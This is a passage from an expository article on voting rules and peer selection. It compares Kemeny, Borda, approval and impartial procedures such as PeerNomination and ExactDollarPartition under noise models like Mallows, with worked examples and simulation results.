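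The logarithm also depends on φ staying fixed as the list grows. Under the normalised dispersion that Boehmer and colleagues recommend, φ rises as the list gets longer, and 1 − φ shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n. The minimum number of votes then grows faster than the number of candidates, so the theorem, though correct, is little reassurance for a growing conference.

Some familiar rules do far worse even at a fixed φ. Plurality voting counts only first places, so it can separate two weak candidates only if somebody ranks one of them first. With 20 candidates and φ = 2/3, the second-weakest comes first in about one vote in 4,400, and the weakest in about one in 6,600. With 100 candidates, the chance for the second-weakest is about one in 5 × 10¹⁷. Caragiannis and colleagues prove that the number of votes plurality needs to recover the whole order grows exponentially with the number of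 candidates. This result does not cover finding only the winner.

Borda's method avoids this problem because it uses every position on each list. Caragiannis and colleagues proved only that the number of votes it needs grows no faster than about the square of the number of candidates. *Federated Aggregation of Mallows Rankings* (2024) later proved that, for any fixed φ, a number of votes logarithmic in the number of candidates is enough for Borda too. So if the noise model is right and votes are plentiful, adding up scores recovers the true order about as reliably as a method that requires solving an NP-hard problem, but the choice of rule matters more when votes are scarce.

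Votes are even scarcer when each reviewer sees only a bundle of the candidates. Fotakis and colleagues proved that recovering the full ranking depends on how many times each pair of candidates appears in the same bundle, and that this number must grow with the logarithm of n. Larger bundles reduce the number of reviewers needed, but each pair must still be compared as many times. When 100 authors review five papers each, most pairs of papers never appear in the same bundle, so the full ranking can't be recovered, although choosing the best few papers may not require it.

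### A defence without a true ranking

Young also defends the Kemeny ranking to people who reject the idea of a true order. One argument treats it as an average. If distance is measured by Kendall tau, the Kemeny ranking is the median of the votes, since it minimises the sum of the distances to them. The mean would minimise the sum of the squared distances, and Young uses an example to show why that is less attractive. Of 41 voters, 21 submit a, b, c; 5 submit b, c, a; 4 submit c, a, b; and 11 submit c, b, a. The median is a, b, c, because more than half the voters submitted it. The mean is b, a, c, even though that majority put a first, because squaring gives extra weight to the lists furthest from the rest.

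The other argument starts from axioms, the properties that a fair rule ought to have. Young uses five:

- The rule treats all voters alike.
- It treats all candidates alike.
- If every voter ranks x above y, so does the result.
- If two groups of voters reach the same ranking separately, they also reach it when they vote together.
- Candidates who stand next to one another in the result keep the same order if everyone else drops out.

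Kemeny's rule is the only one that satisfies all five axioms. The last, local independence of irrelevant alternatives, distinguishes it from Borda's method. This axiom is a weaker form of a condition in Arrow's impossibility theorem that the order of two candidates depends only on how voters rank those two. No reasonable rule can meet the full condition with three or more candidates. Kemeny's rule meets the local version because, if a block of adjacent candidates were not in their own best order, rearranging them would increase the ranking's support without changing the order of any other pair.

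Young illustrates the difference with 100 voters and six options, three of which are weak and lose to each of the other three. Borda's method ranks the strong options b, a, c when they stand alone, but c, a, b when the weak ones are added. The Kemeny ranking orders them a, b, c in both cases. Under Borda's method, a batch of weak submissions could therefore reverse the order of the strong ones.

This argument will not persuade a supporter of Borda's method who thinks that comparisons with third candidates carry information about how good a and b are. The argument also assumes complete rankings. When reviewers read different bundles, the result depends on who received which papers, and it is no longer obvious what it means to treat all reviewers and papers alike.

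### Voters who want their own order to win

Both defences assume that votes are honest. Lederer (2026), in *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation*, considers voters who want the result to be as close as possible to their own list in Kendall tau distance. A rule is strategyproof in this sense if no voter can ever bring the result closer to their true list by submitting a false one.

Kemeny's rule is strategyproof with up to three candidates, given suitable tie-breaking, but not with four. In Lederer's example, five voters submit a, b, c, d; c, d, a, b; d, b, a, c; b, c, d, a; and a, d, c, b. The Kemeny ranking is d, a, b, c, which is at distance 4 from the fourth voter's list. If that voter falsely reports c, b, d, a, the result changes to c, d, a, b, at distance 3 from the voter's true list. The false report moves the voter's favourite, b, from third place to last, but moves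 the second choice, c, from last to first.

Switching to another rule would not solve the problem. Lederer proves that no strategyproof rule can both treat all voters alike and respect unanimous preferences between two candidates if there are at least five candidates and an even number of voters, or four candidates and a multiple of four voters. The proof relies on a computer search, which Lederer verified with the proof assistant Isabelle. The restriction to even numbers matters, because such rules do exist for four candidates and three or five voters. But with four candidates and three or more voters, no strategyproof rule always follows the majority order when there is one.

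A voter can also gain a lot by lying. Lederer counts the pairs of candidates on which the result agrees with the voter's true list, and divides the count after a lie by the count after an honest vote. Under Kemeny's rule with ten candidates, the worst-case ratio is between 35 and 45. Under Borda's method the ratio has no limit, because a voter whose honest vote leads to no agreement can get some by lying.

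How much this matters for peer review depends on what reviewers want. A reviewer who wants only the correct order, and who trusts the noise model and the honesty of the others, has no reason to lie. If all orders seemed equally likely at the start, the Kemeny ranking of the honest votes has the highest possible chance of being exactly right. A lie cannot improve that chance, because it amounts to applying a different rule to the same judgements. Lederer's voters would rather have their own list win, even though under the model the group's estimate is better.

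Reviewers who are also authors have a third motive, getting their own paper selected. A procedure is impartial if misreporting cannot help them do this. Lederer's requirement is different. A procedure that ignores a reviewer's opinions when deciding on that reviewer's own paper can be impartial and still let the reviewer shift the ranking of the other papers towards the order they prefer.

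## Estimating the best candidate or the best few

A journal that gives a prize for the best paper of the year doesn't need to rank the others. The paper at the top of the Kemeny ranking, the single most likely ranking, is not always the one most likely to be best. The probability that paper c is best is the sum of the probabilities of all rankings that start with c. A paper that heads several fairly likely rankings can therefore be more likely to be best than the paper that heads the Kemeny ranking.

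Young gives an example with 60 voters and three candidates. The voters prefer b to a by 37 to 23, c to a by 31 to 29, and c to b by 31 to 29. All three majorities agree with the ranking c, b, a, so that is the Kemeny ranking. But b has the highest Borda score, with 37 + 29 = 66, against 62 for c and 52 for a. The table gives the support for each ranking and the probability that it is the true order, assuming all six were equally likely before the vote.

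| Ranking | Support | Probability at p = 0.52 | Probability at p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| c, b, a | 99 | 29% | 61% |
| b, c, a | 97 | 25% | 27% |
| b, a, c | 95 | 21% | 12% |
| c, a, b | 85 | 10% | 0.2% |
| a, c, b | 83 | 8% | 0.1% |
| a, b, c | 81 | 7% | 0.04% |

Adding up the rows that start with the same candidate gives the probability that the candidate is best. At p = 0.52, the probability is 46% for b, 39% for c and 15% for a. At p = 0.6, it is 61% for c, 39% for b and almost zero for a.

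To find where the answer changes, write r for p/(1 − p). The total for b is proportional to r⁹⁷ + r⁹⁵, and the total for c to r⁹⁹ + r⁸⁵. Dividing both by r⁸⁵ shows that b is more likely to be best when

r¹² + r¹⁰ > r¹⁴ + 1.

This holds for r between 1 and about 1.253, or p below about 0.556. Above that, c is the better choice. Unlike the Kemeny ranking, the most likely winner depends on p, so the editors need at least a rough idea of how accurate the reviewers are.

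The candidate most likely to be best can even differ from the one whom most voters rank first. Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia (2014) construct a family of such elections in *A Statistical Decision-Theoretic Framework for Social Choice*. In one of them, 11 of 20 voters rank the candidates c, b, x, y and the other nine rank them b, x, y, c. At p = 0.55, b is about 1.4 times as likely as c to be best, although a majority rank c first. Almost all of c's probability comes from one order, c, b, x, y. Three orders that start with b are each less likely than that one, but together they are more likely. Azari Soufiani and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever φ is above 1/√2, or p below about 0.586, and leave open whether it can happen with less noise.

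The choice between the two estimates depends on which errors matter. If every wrong ranking is equally bad, the Kemeny ranking is the right estimate. If only picking the wrong winner matters, the right estimate is the candidate most likely to be first, found by adding up the probabilities of all the rankings that put each candidate first.

### Voters who are barely better than chance

When p is very close to one half, the candidate most likely to be best is the one with the highest Borda score. If r = 1 + δ, where δ is tiny, then rˢ is approximately 1 + δs, so adding up the likelihoods of many rankings amounts to adding up their supports. Every candidate heads the same number of rankings, (n − 1)!, so the candidate most likely to be best is the one for whom the rankings it heads have the highest average support.

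The average support for the rankings that start with b is b's Borda score plus a constant. Each of these rankings puts b above every rival, so each has the support of every pairwise vote cast for b, and the number of those votes is b's Borda score. Any two of the other candidates appear in one order in half of these rankings and in the opposite order in the other half, so with V voters, that pair adds V/2 to the average, however people voted on it. In Young's example the constant is 30, and the averages are 96 for b, 92 for c and 82 for a.

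Young found this limit for a single winner, and Procaccia, Reddi and Shah (2012) proved it in general in *A Maximum Likelihood Approach For Selecting Sets of Alternatives*. Candidates with equal Borda scores need not be equally likely to be best, because the approximation drops terms that can differ between them. Elkind and Shah give an example with three votes: a, b, c, d; d, a, b, c; and c, d, b, a. Candidates a and d both score 5, but d is more likely to be best at every noise level. If d is at the top, the other three can be ranked a, b, c, which agrees with every majority among them. If a is at the top, the majorities among b, c and d form a cycle, so any order of those three contradicts at least one majority.

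The proof by Procaccia and colleagues covers only extreme noise. For 10 voters and 10 candidates, it requires φ to be within 2⁻⁴⁵⁰ of 1. This is far stricter than necessary, at least in Young's example, where the Borda winner remains the best choice down to a φ of about 0.8.

The threshold for high noise also depends on the number of voters. If ten identical voters replaced each of Young's 60, every support would be ten times as large, and b would be the better choice only for p below about 0.506. Borda's method is therefore the right one when all the votes together contain little information, which can happen with a few fairly good reviewers as well as with many poor ones. As the number of voters grows, the rules come to agree. Azari Soufiani and colleagues prove that if the votes come from a Mallows model, the probability that the top candidate in the Kemeny ranking and the candidate most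 likely to be best are both the true best candidate approaches 1.

Borda's method is the best one under a different noise model, and this result does not require extreme noise. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) presents the model, which is by Conitzer and Sandholm. It has no separate noise setting, and each place on a voter's list is half as likely as the place above it to hold the true best candidate. If the other candidates fall in random order, the probability of a vote depends only on where the best candidate stands. Multiplying these probabilities over the voters gives a constant times 2 to the power of that candidate's Borda score. The Mallows model also makes each lower place less likely for the best candidate, by a factor of φ, but the order of the others is informative too, so Borda's method is not always the best one there.

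### Accurate voters

When voters are accurate enough, the candidate most likely to be the best is the one at the top of the Kemeny ranking, because that ranking alone is more likely than all the rankings that start with any other given candidate combined. Suppose c heads the Kemeny ranking, and every ranking that starts with b has at least one more dissenting vote than the Kemeny ranking. Each of the (n − 1)! rankings that start with b is then at most φ times as likely as the Kemeny ranking. If φ is below 1/(n − 1)!, their total likelihood is less than that of the Kemeny ranking, so c is more likely than b to be the best candidate.

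For three candidates, this guarantees that c is the most likely winner if p is above two-thirds. For ten candidates, the guarantee holds only if φ is below 1/362,880. Voters that accurate would submit nearly identical lists, so the guarantee has little practical use.

The noise level φ affects how hard the computation is. Procaccia and colleagues show that finding the likeliest winner is NP-hard, since a method that worked at every noise level would also find the top candidate in a Kemeny ranking. Azari Soufiani and colleagues prove that the problem remains NP-hard at any fixed φ. Copying every vote t times has the same effect as replacing φ with φᵗ, so an election with many noisy voters can be as hard as one with a few accurate voters. In the high-noise limit, the computation is easy when a single candidate has the highest Borda score. Elkind and Shah conjecture that choosing among tied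 candidates is NP-hard, but they could not prove it.

Elkind and Shah simulated elections with five or seven voters and five or seven candidates. In more than 80% of them, the same candidate was the most likely winner at every noise level (every p above one half). They left out elections with three candidates, saying that the Borda and Kemeny winners always coincide there, but Young's example shows that they can differ.

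### Young's shortcut

Young calculated the likeliest winner by a simpler method, which treats each pair as a separate question. If c beats b by w votes, the probability that c really is better than b is

1/(1 + φʷ),

where w is negative if c lost. Multiplying these probabilities over all of c's rivals gives a probability that c is best. Nobody has to add up rankings, so the computation is fast even for long lists.

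With three candidates, the shortcut gives the right odds, because b can beat both a and c in only two cases, one with a better than c and one with c better than a. These are the two rankings that put b first (b, a, c and b, c, a). Young concluded that when voters are accurate, the best choice is the minimax winner, the candidate whose worst pairwise defeat is the narrowest.

Elkind and Shah write that this analysis "appears to be flawed" because it allows the truth to contain cycles. Azari Soufiani and colleagues report that later work by Xia confirmed this reading. The difference starts to matter with four candidates. Suppose 60 voters prefer a to b by 40 to 20, b to c by 40 to 20, and c to a by 38 to 22, and each of these three beats a fourth candidate, d, by 31 to 29. The minimax winner is d because its losses are all narrow, even though it loses to every other candidate.

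At p = 0.6, the shortcut makes d about 28 times as likely as a to be best, whereas adding up the probabilities of the rankings makes a about 13 times as likely as d. The majorities among a, b and c form a cycle, so any true ranking must contradict at least one of them, even a ranking with d at the top. The shortcut allows all three majorities to be correct, so only d's three narrow defeats count against d. It also gives about a 97% probability that no candidate is best, which is impossible if the candidates have a true order.

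Elkind and Shah show that when voters are very accurate and the truth can be cyclic, the most likely winner is a candidate with the smallest total margin of defeat. Tideman had proposed this rule, and it differs from minimax, which looks only at each candidate's worst defeat. The total matters because, as φ falls towards 0, a defeat by w votes multiplies a candidate's probability by roughly φʷ, so the margins of all its defeats add up. In a cycle of three, each candidate loses only once, so the total is the same as the worst defeat. This may be why an example with three candidates led Young to minimax.

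The shortcut is still a useful approximation. In Elkind and Shah's simulations, adding up rankings and multiplying over pairs seldom led to different winners, and they differed least in the versions meant for very noisy voters.

### Choosing several candidates

With more than one place to fill, the best method depends on what counts as success. Procaccia and colleagues distinguish three goals for a selection of k candidates:

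- It contains the best candidate.
- It consists of exactly the true top k.
- It lists the true top k in the correct order.

Their main interest was the first goal, which came from EteRNA, an online game in which players design RNA molecules. Players propose thousands of designs a week, but a laboratory can synthesise only a few. One great design among those few is enough, because the laboratory tests will identify it. A prize committee drawing up a shortlist is in the same position if its members can then study the shortlisted papers closely. An editor filling k places in a journal has a goal closer to the second.

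Some of these goals are much harder to achieve than others. Suppose again that three reviewers submit the rankings A, B, D, C; B, A, C, D; and C, A, B, D. At p = 0.6, an editor who picks A and B has the following chances of success.

| Goal | Probability |
|---|---|
| The best paper is A or B | 79% |
| A and B are the top two | 46% |
| A is best and B is second | 28% |
| The complete order is A, B, C, D | 17% |

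Recall is more forgiving than the second goal because it gives partial credit. The expected recall for A and B is 72%.

Procaccia and colleagues prove that finding the best selection is NP-hard for all three goals, apart from trivial cases such as selecting everyone. With very noisy voters, however, the k candidates with the highest Borda scores are the best selection for the first two goals.

For the first goal, this follows from the result for a single winner. Only one candidate can be best, so the optimal shortlist consists of the k candidates most likely to be best. For the second goal, we need the average support of the rankings that put a given set at the top. This depends on the number of votes for a member of the set over an outsider. The members' total Borda score counts these votes plus the votes between members. Each pair of members accounts for exactly V votes, one from each voter,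 so the votes between members add the same amount for every set of size k. The set with the highest total Borda score therefore has the highest average support. Similar averaging shows that this set also has the highest expected recall.

The third goal requires a correction for the order within the selection. The score of an ordered list is the sum of its members' Borda scores, minus the number of pairwise votes that contradict the list's order. For a list of one candidate (k = 1) this is Borda's method, and for a list of all the candidates (k = n) it is Kemeny's rule. In Young's example, the rule picks b as the single best candidate, but gives c and then b as the best two in order. The two answers are compatible, because the rankings that put b first have the highest total likelihood, while the single most likely ranking starts with c and then b.

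### Borda's method in simulations

Procaccia and colleagues also tested whether these results are useful at noise levels far from the limit. In their main setting, 10 voters ranked 10 candidates with p = 0.55, so each voter got about 37% of the pairs wrong. They compared Borda's method with Kemeny's rule, plurality, approval of each voter's top k, minimax and Copeland's method, using 10,000 simulated elections for each result. Because the exact optimum is hard to compute, they estimated it from a random sample of likely rankings.

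Borda's method was much better than the other rules at including the best candidate, and almost as good as the estimated optimum. It also did best at finding the exact top set. The results were similar with 20 candidates, 100 voters and p = 0.505. The top of the Kemeny ranking did poorly on these goals.

With 10 candidates and 10 voters at p = 0.55, no rule found the exact top set, of any size from one to five, in more than 40% of the elections. A random guess would pick the single best candidate 10% of the time.

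The size of Borda's advantage depends partly on the choice of p. Procaccia and colleagues avoided values at which the rules nearly always fail or nearly always succeed. At p = 0.6, where each voter gets about 26% of the pairs wrong, Borda's method still led, but by less, and most of the rules were highly accurate with only ten voters. The choice between Borda's method and Kemeny's rule therefore matters mainly when votes are informative but scarce or very noisy.

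These simulations also drew their votes from the model that the theory assumes. *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah and Wainwright, 2015) offers some support for counting when the model is wrong. It uses separate pairwise comparisons and ranks items by the number of comparisons won, a form of the Borda score. This method needs only a constant factor more data than the theoretical minimum to find the top k. The guarantee holds for any probabilities of one item beating another, so some neighbouring pairs can be harder to judge than others.

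### Ballots that name only the favourites

Ranking a long list is hard, and many procedures ask voters only to name their top few candidates. In *Is Approval Voting Optimal Given Approval Votes?*, Procaccia and Shah (2015) ask how best to use such ballots. They assume that each voter reports the top k candidates of a complete Mallows ranking, without ordering them. They prove that the candidates with the most approvals are exactly those most likely to be best, for every φ between 0 and 1. The answer therefore no longer depends on the noise level, and finding it is no longer NP-hard.

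The proof compares possible true orders two at a time, pairing each order that has a at the top with the order obtained by swapping a and b. A ballot contradicts an order on a pair of candidates if it approves the lower one but not the higher one. If g candidates stand between a and b, the swap changes the total number of contradictions by g + 1 times a's approvals minus b's, that is, by (g + 1) × (a's approvals − b's approvals). So if a has more approvals, each order with a at the top is more likely than its partner with b at the top. Summing over all the pairs shows that a is more likely than b to be the best candidate.

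Complete rankings lack this property. In Young's example, the ranking c, b, a has 2 more votes of support than b, c, a, but c, a, b has 10 fewer than b, a, c. The first comparison favours c and the second favours b, so the answer depends on p.

Counting approvals makes the best use of approval ballots, but these ballots leave out ranking information that Borda's method could have used. Procaccia and colleagues recommended that EteRNA replace approvals with Borda scores. Nobody can rank thousands of designs, so they suggested basing the scores on partial rankings or pairwise comparisons.

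The result also depends on measuring errors by Kendall tau distance. Procaccia and Shah give an example in which five voters approve two candidates each: {b, c}, {b, c}, {a, d}, {a, b} and {a, c}. Candidates a, b and c have three approvals each, and under the Kendall tau distance they are equally likely to be best. But if the noise depends, for example, on the number of positions at which two rankings have different candidates, then b and c are more likely than a to be best. Approval counts don't show which candidates were approved together, and one of a's approvals came from a voter who also approved d, whom nobody else approved.

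Procaccia and Shah tested how much this matters in practice, using data from online workers who ranked four images by number of dots and four states of a sliding puzzle by distance from the solution. Both tasks have a correct order. They kept only each worker's top two items, and compared counting these as approvals with a rule fitted to the actual pattern of errors in 90% of the data. The fitted rule found the best item more often, but by at most 4.5%. With four items, fitting the rule meant estimating only six probabilities. Longer lists would require far more training data, which few journals could collect.

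### How many candidates to name

If the goal is a single winner, it seems natural to ask each voter for a single name. Garg, Gelauff and colleagues (2019), in *Who is in Your Top Three?*, show that this can waste most of the votes. Suppose a is better than b. Let t be the probability that a voter approves a but not b, and u the probability that a voter approves b but not a. After V votes, the probability that b is wrongly ahead of a is at most

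(1 − (√t − √u)²)ⱽ.

Only voters who approve exactly one of two candidates, a and b, help to show which is better. With 50 candidates and voters who choose almost at random, a voter who names one favourite will name a or b only about 4% of the time, while a voter who names 25 will approve exactly one of them about half the time.

The best number of candidates for each voter to name therefore depends on the noise. In the Mallows model, Garg and colleagues find that voters should name one candidate if the goal is to choose one winner and φ is below about 0.5. With 50 candidates and φ = 0.999, they should name 25, even to choose one winner. Accurate voters should name as many candidates as there are places to fill, while very noisy voters should name about half the candidates, regardless of the number of places.

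Garg and colleagues then looked at real elections, including several in which residents of American cities voted on how to spend part of the public budget. For a 2016 vote in Boston, they repeatedly drew samples of 400 voters. The eventual winner came first in about 80% of samples when each voter named one project, and in 99.9% when each named two. The winning project was often second on voters' lists, while its main rival was often outside the top three.

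Across their elections, the best number of names to ask voters for behaved roughly as it would in a Mallows model with φ between 0.8 and 0.9. They suggest asking for about six when choosing four winners from a little over ten candidates. They stress that the votes do not really follow a Mallows model, because some projects divided opinion. The "correct" winner in these tests is the one that wins when all the ballots are counted. The results therefore show how quickly a sample of ballots settles on the final outcome, which may not be the best project, if one exists.

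Varying the number of candidates each voter approves helps with some goals but not others. Allouche, Lang and Yger (2021), in *Truth-tracking via Approval Voting*, cite a proof by Caragiannis and Micha that recovering a complete ranking takes exponentially many voters if everyone approves the same number of candidates, but far fewer if that number is random. A fixed number makes some pairs at the top or bottom of the ranking very hard to separate. Garg and colleagues prove that randomising the number does not help to select a fixed number of winners in the Mallows model. The hardest pair to separate in that task is always the last candidate who should win and the first who should not, so every voter can approve whichever number of candidates separates those two fastest.

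Voters can also choose how many candidates to name. Allouche and colleagues study ballots on which people tick every answer they think might be correct. Someone who ticks one answer is probably surer than someone who ticks four, so a short ballot should often count for more. In one of their noise models, the maximum likelihood rule gives each approval on a ballot with j names a weight of 1/j. On three collections of image-labelling tasks, rules of this kind outperformed a plain count of approvals, and the best of them came from a variant of the Condorcet noise model. A reviewer who recommends one paper in ten might deserve more weight than one who recommends five, but only if both are trying to identify the same best paper. If one is merely stricter, ballot length is weak evidence of how much either knows.

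## Testing paper selection against a simulated true ranking

Most of the results so far concern voters who rank every candidate and want only to find the best one. In peer selection, each reviewer sees only some of the papers and also has papers in the competition. No formula gives the best procedure for this setting, so researchers simulate reviews of papers with a known true order and compare the procedures by recall, the share of the truly best papers that each one selects.

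### From telescope time to simulated grant rounds

The idea goes back to *Telescope time without tears* (Merrifield and Saari, 2009). The European Southern Observatory had given Merrifield, an astronomer on its programme committee, three weeks to assess 113 applications. At 20 minutes each, that is a full working week. The paper proposes that the applicants review one another instead. Each applicant ranks m applications from the same sub-field, and anyone who fails to do so drops out. The observatory adds up the Borda scores and divides each total by m(m − 1), the highest possible score. Applicants whose own lists agree well with the combined list then move up a few places.

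To test this, they simulated 100 applications with a known order of merit. The simulated reviewers could not tell apart applications within ten places of each other, but ranked all others correctly. Even with two applications per reviewer, the scores picked out the top applications reasonably well. With eight, the remaining error was about as large as the reviewers' ten-place uncertainty. They assumed a true order only for testing, and the same article calls a single ordered list of scientific merit "at best an over-simplification and at worst a complete fantasy".

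The US National Science Foundation tried a version of the scheme in 2013, in its programme on sensors and sensing systems. Naghizadeh and Liu (2013) describe the rules in *Incentives, Quality, and Risks*. The programme sorted proposals into groups of 25 to 40, and each applicant ranked seven proposals. A bonus for agreeing with the group could raise an applicant's own proposal by at most about two places.

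Haris Aziz and four co-authors based their simulations on this pilot in *Strategyproof Peer Selection using Randomization, Partitioning, and Apportionment*. They used 130 proposals, 15 to 35 winners and bundles of 5 to 15 proposals. In each run, they assigned the bundles at random, drew the votes from a Mallows model, turned them into Borda scores and counted how many of the true top k proposals each procedure selected.

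Lev and colleagues assume a true order because it makes such comparisons objective. Aziz and his co-authors also measured how closely each procedure matched the Borda winners, which requires no true order but treats Borda's method as the standard.

### Errors without mistakes

A good paper can lose even when every reviewer is perfect, because its bundles may happen to contain several better ones. Suppose a paper has true rank r among n papers. It comes y-th in a bundle if y − 1 of the other m − 1 papers come from the r − 1 better ones and the remaining m − y come from the n − r worse ones. With random bundles, the probability of this is

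C(r − 1, y − 1) × C(n − r, m − y) / C(n − 1, m − 1),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

A paper's chance of acceptance depends on the selection procedure. In PeerNomination, the procedure that Lev and colleagues study, each reviewer nominates the top k/n of their bundle, and a paper is accepted if at least half of its reviewers nominate it. With n = 100, k = 25 and m = 8, each reviewer nominates two of their eight papers, and a paper needs at least four nominations.

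The paper ranked 10th comes first in a bundle with probability 0.50 and second with probability 0.38, so a perfect reviewer nominates it with probability q = 0.88. If the eight bundles are independent, the probability of at least four nominations is the sum of

C(8, i) × qⁱ × (1 − q)⁸⁻ⁱ

for i from 4 to 8. The bundles are not quite independent, but Lev and colleagues found that this makes a negligible difference when n is large.

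| True rank | Chance that one reviewer nominates it | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 88% | 99.9% |
| 20 | 60% | 82% |
| 25 | 46% | 54% |
| 26 | 43% | 48% |
| 30 | 34% | 26% |
| 35 | 24% | 9% |

The 10th paper is almost certain of a place. The 25th deserves the last place but gets in only slightly more often than the 26th. Expected recall of the true top 25 is about 91%, so two or three deserving papers are rejected in a typical round even though nobody has misjudged anything. Larger bundles narrow the band of ranks in which luck matters, but they give every reviewer more work.

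### Why Borda's method is the comparison

Borda's method makes very good use of small bundles when reviewers are accurate. Suppose the pool of papers is very large, and let x be the share of papers that are better than a given paper. Its m reviewers each compare it with m − 1 others, so perfect reviews give m(m − 1) independent comparisons, each of which the paper wins with probability 1 − x. The Borda score is the number of wins, and the individual results contain no further information about x.

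Caragiannis, Krimpas and Voudouris (2016), in *How effective can simple ordinal peer grading be?*, prove that with perfect reviewers, no rule that uses only the places each paper received beats Borda's. A rule could also consider which papers each paper beat, and perfect reviewers' comparisons would form long, reliable chains. Caragiannis et al. report that one rule using more than these places did remarkably well with perfect reviewers but poorly with noisy ones.

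They were interested in online courses, where students rank one another's exam papers. To measure realistic errors, they gave 136 students at a Greek university bundles of six mock exam papers with a known correct order. Only 46% of the students put the best paper first, and 52% put the worst one last. They then simulated 10,000 students who made errors at these rates. Borda's method put 79.6% of all pairs in the right order, compared with 80.1% for the best rule in its class. With perfect graders, Borda's method reached 92%, so most of the loss came from the students' errors and the small bundles, and hardly any from the choice of rule.

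The best rules for noisy graders can produce odd rankings. When some graders were far more accurate than others, the best rule ranked a paper with five first places and one last place above a paper with five first places and one second place. This is probably because a last place for such a paper is almost certainly a grader's mistake, while a second place may be correct. Borda's method penalises the last place heavily, yet it came within about 1.5 percentage points of the best rule on every measure.

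Other simulations gave similar results. In *Aggregating partial rankings with applications to peer grading* (2014), Borda's method recovered more than 88% of the true order from bundles of eight, with graders of widely varying ability. *Optimizing positional scoring rules for rank aggregation* (Caragiannis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues, 2016) tested well-known scoring rules on two real sets of rankings and under two noise models other than Mallows. The rules recovered almost all of the pairwise orderings they were supposed to find.

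Borda's method therefore shows roughly how accurately papers can be selected from honest votes. It is not impartial, so the gap in accuracy between it and an impartial procedure measures how much is lost by requiring impartiality.

### Reviewers who are also candidates

Under Borda's method, an author close to the cut-off can gain by ranking strong rivals last. The National Science Foundation's bonus was meant to discourage this. Naghizadeh and Liu found that the bonus can remove the gain from a crude lie, in which an applicant near the cut-off reverses the whole list. But it did not deter collusion, and a coalition of only two applicants could do significant harm.

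The bonus also changes what reviewers report. The pilot told them to rank proposals as they thought the group would, and rewarded them for guessing right. A reviewer who admires a risky proposal should then rank it low if they expect the group to do so. The noise model justifies adding up votes because it treats each vote as an independent estimate of the true ranking, and reviewers' guesses about one another's opinions are not independent. Naghizadeh and Liu found that, even with honest reviews, proposals with mixed reviews fared worse and the weaker of equally controversial proposals had an unfair advantage. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) still treats it as an open question whether review by fellow applicants favours safe work.

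Recent theory gives the bonus more support. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (2026) studies a reward that depends on how many pairs a reviewer orders the same way as a peer, and proves that honest reporting is the best way to earn it under a broad class of models that includes Mallows. If two reviewers both perceive noisy versions of the truth, each one's honest ranking is also their best guess at the other's. The proof excludes the case where reviewers can coordinate on something else, such as the prestige of the authors' institutions. It also covers only the reward, but applicants have another reason to lie, which is to push rivals down.

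Impartial procedures instead prevent reviewers' reports from affecting their own chances of selection. The simplest is Partition, which divides the authors into clusters, has them review only papers from other clusters, and takes a fixed number of winners from each cluster. It can reject better papers in favor of weaker ones when the good papers are unevenly spread. Suppose 18 authors in three clusters compete for six places, and four of the six papers with the best reviews are in the first cluster and two are in the second. Partition still takes two winners from each cluster, so two of the best six papers lose their places to lower-rated papers from the third.

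Credible Subset starts with the k highest-scoring papers and adds the paper of every author who could have reached the top k by giving all rivals zero. It then usually draws k winners at random from the enlarged group. To remove the last incentive to lie, it sometimes selects no papers at all, which a funding agency would be very unlikely to accept. With 30 places, bundles of nine and no papers to add, this happens with probability 9/39, or 23%, and larger bundles make it more likely.

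ExactDollarPartition, which Aziz and his co-authors designed, keeps the clusters but uses the reviews to set how many places each one gets. Each reviewer divides one imaginary dollar among papers in other clusters, and a cluster that receives 30% of the money gets 30% of the places. Reviewers always spend the whole dollar outside their own cluster, so they cannot change their own cluster's share.

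The shares are rarely whole numbers. If the procedure always rounded 1.5 places up, two clusters with 1.5 places each would get a total of four places instead of three. If it chose which shares to round up by comparing the clusters, a reviewer could help their own cluster by changing how they divide their scores among the others. ExactDollarPartition therefore rounds at random, so that each cluster gets its exact share on average.

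In the simulations, ExactDollarPartition found between 0.5% and 5% more of the top proposals than Partition, and it did much better when the clusters were lopsided. In the setting closest to the pilot, with 30 winners, it selected about one more undeserving proposal than Borda's method did. That is a small loss of accuracy in exchange for impartiality, though the votes contained very little noise.

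Newer work tries to improve impartial procedures with outside information. *Impartial Selection with Predictions* (2025) assumes that the organiser has a prediction, which may be wrong, of who the best candidate is. One of its mechanisms has a setting ρ. On average, the winner receives at least ρ times the highest number of nominations if the prediction is right, and at least 1 − ρ times that number whatever the prediction. A higher ρ therefore gives less protection when the prediction is wrong. These guarantees are measured in nominations, so they don't account for noise in the nominations themselves.

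### PeerNomination

PeerNomination needs no clusters in its basic form. Each reviewer has a nomination quota of km/n, which is the number of winners a bundle would contain if it had the same proportion of winners as the whole pool. With n = 120, k = 25 and m = 9, the quota is 1.875, so each reviewer nominates their first choice and, with probability 0.875, their second. A paper wins if at least half of its reviewers nominate it.

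This is impartial because each paper's selection depends only on its own reviewers. Nobody reviews their own paper, and marking down a rival's paper does not free up a place, because the number of places is not fixed.

The drawback is that the number of winners varies. With 130 papers, 30 places and bundles of nine, perfect reviewers would select slightly more than 27 papers on average. Adding a slack parameter of 0.13 to the quota brings the average close to 30.

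The organiser must choose the slack before seeing the reviews. Otherwise reviewers could withhold support from strong papers, so that too few papers win and the organiser has to raise the quota for everyone, including those reviewers.

Noise also changes the number of winners, and the slack cannot correct for noise of unknown size. If all reviewers voted at random in the setting with 120 papers, each paper would get about one nomination in five reviews, and only about three papers instead of 25 would reach a majority. In very small groups, it can happen that nobody wins or that everybody does. Lev and colleagues give an example with three authors, one place and reviews that form a cycle, in which each author wins independently with probability 2/3. The probability that nobody wins is then 1/27, and the probability that all three win is 8/27.

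In low-noise tests by Mattei, Turrini and Zhydkov, PeerNomination had a higher recall than ExactDollarPartition in most settings and came close to Borda's method with bundles of nine papers. With bundles of five, it did worse than ExactDollarPartition, which uses each reviewer's full ranking. PeerNomination uses only nominations, and reviewers with five papers nominate little more than one each, so it discards most of what they know.

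### Weighting reviewers by their disagreements

If we knew how accurate each reviewer was, we could weight their votes, as Young did for the central bank committee. Lev and colleagues infer accuracy from the reviews. When most reviewers are accurate, the majority on a paper is usually right, by the argument of Condorcet's jury theorem. A reviewer who often disagrees with the other reviewers of the same papers is therefore probably inaccurate.

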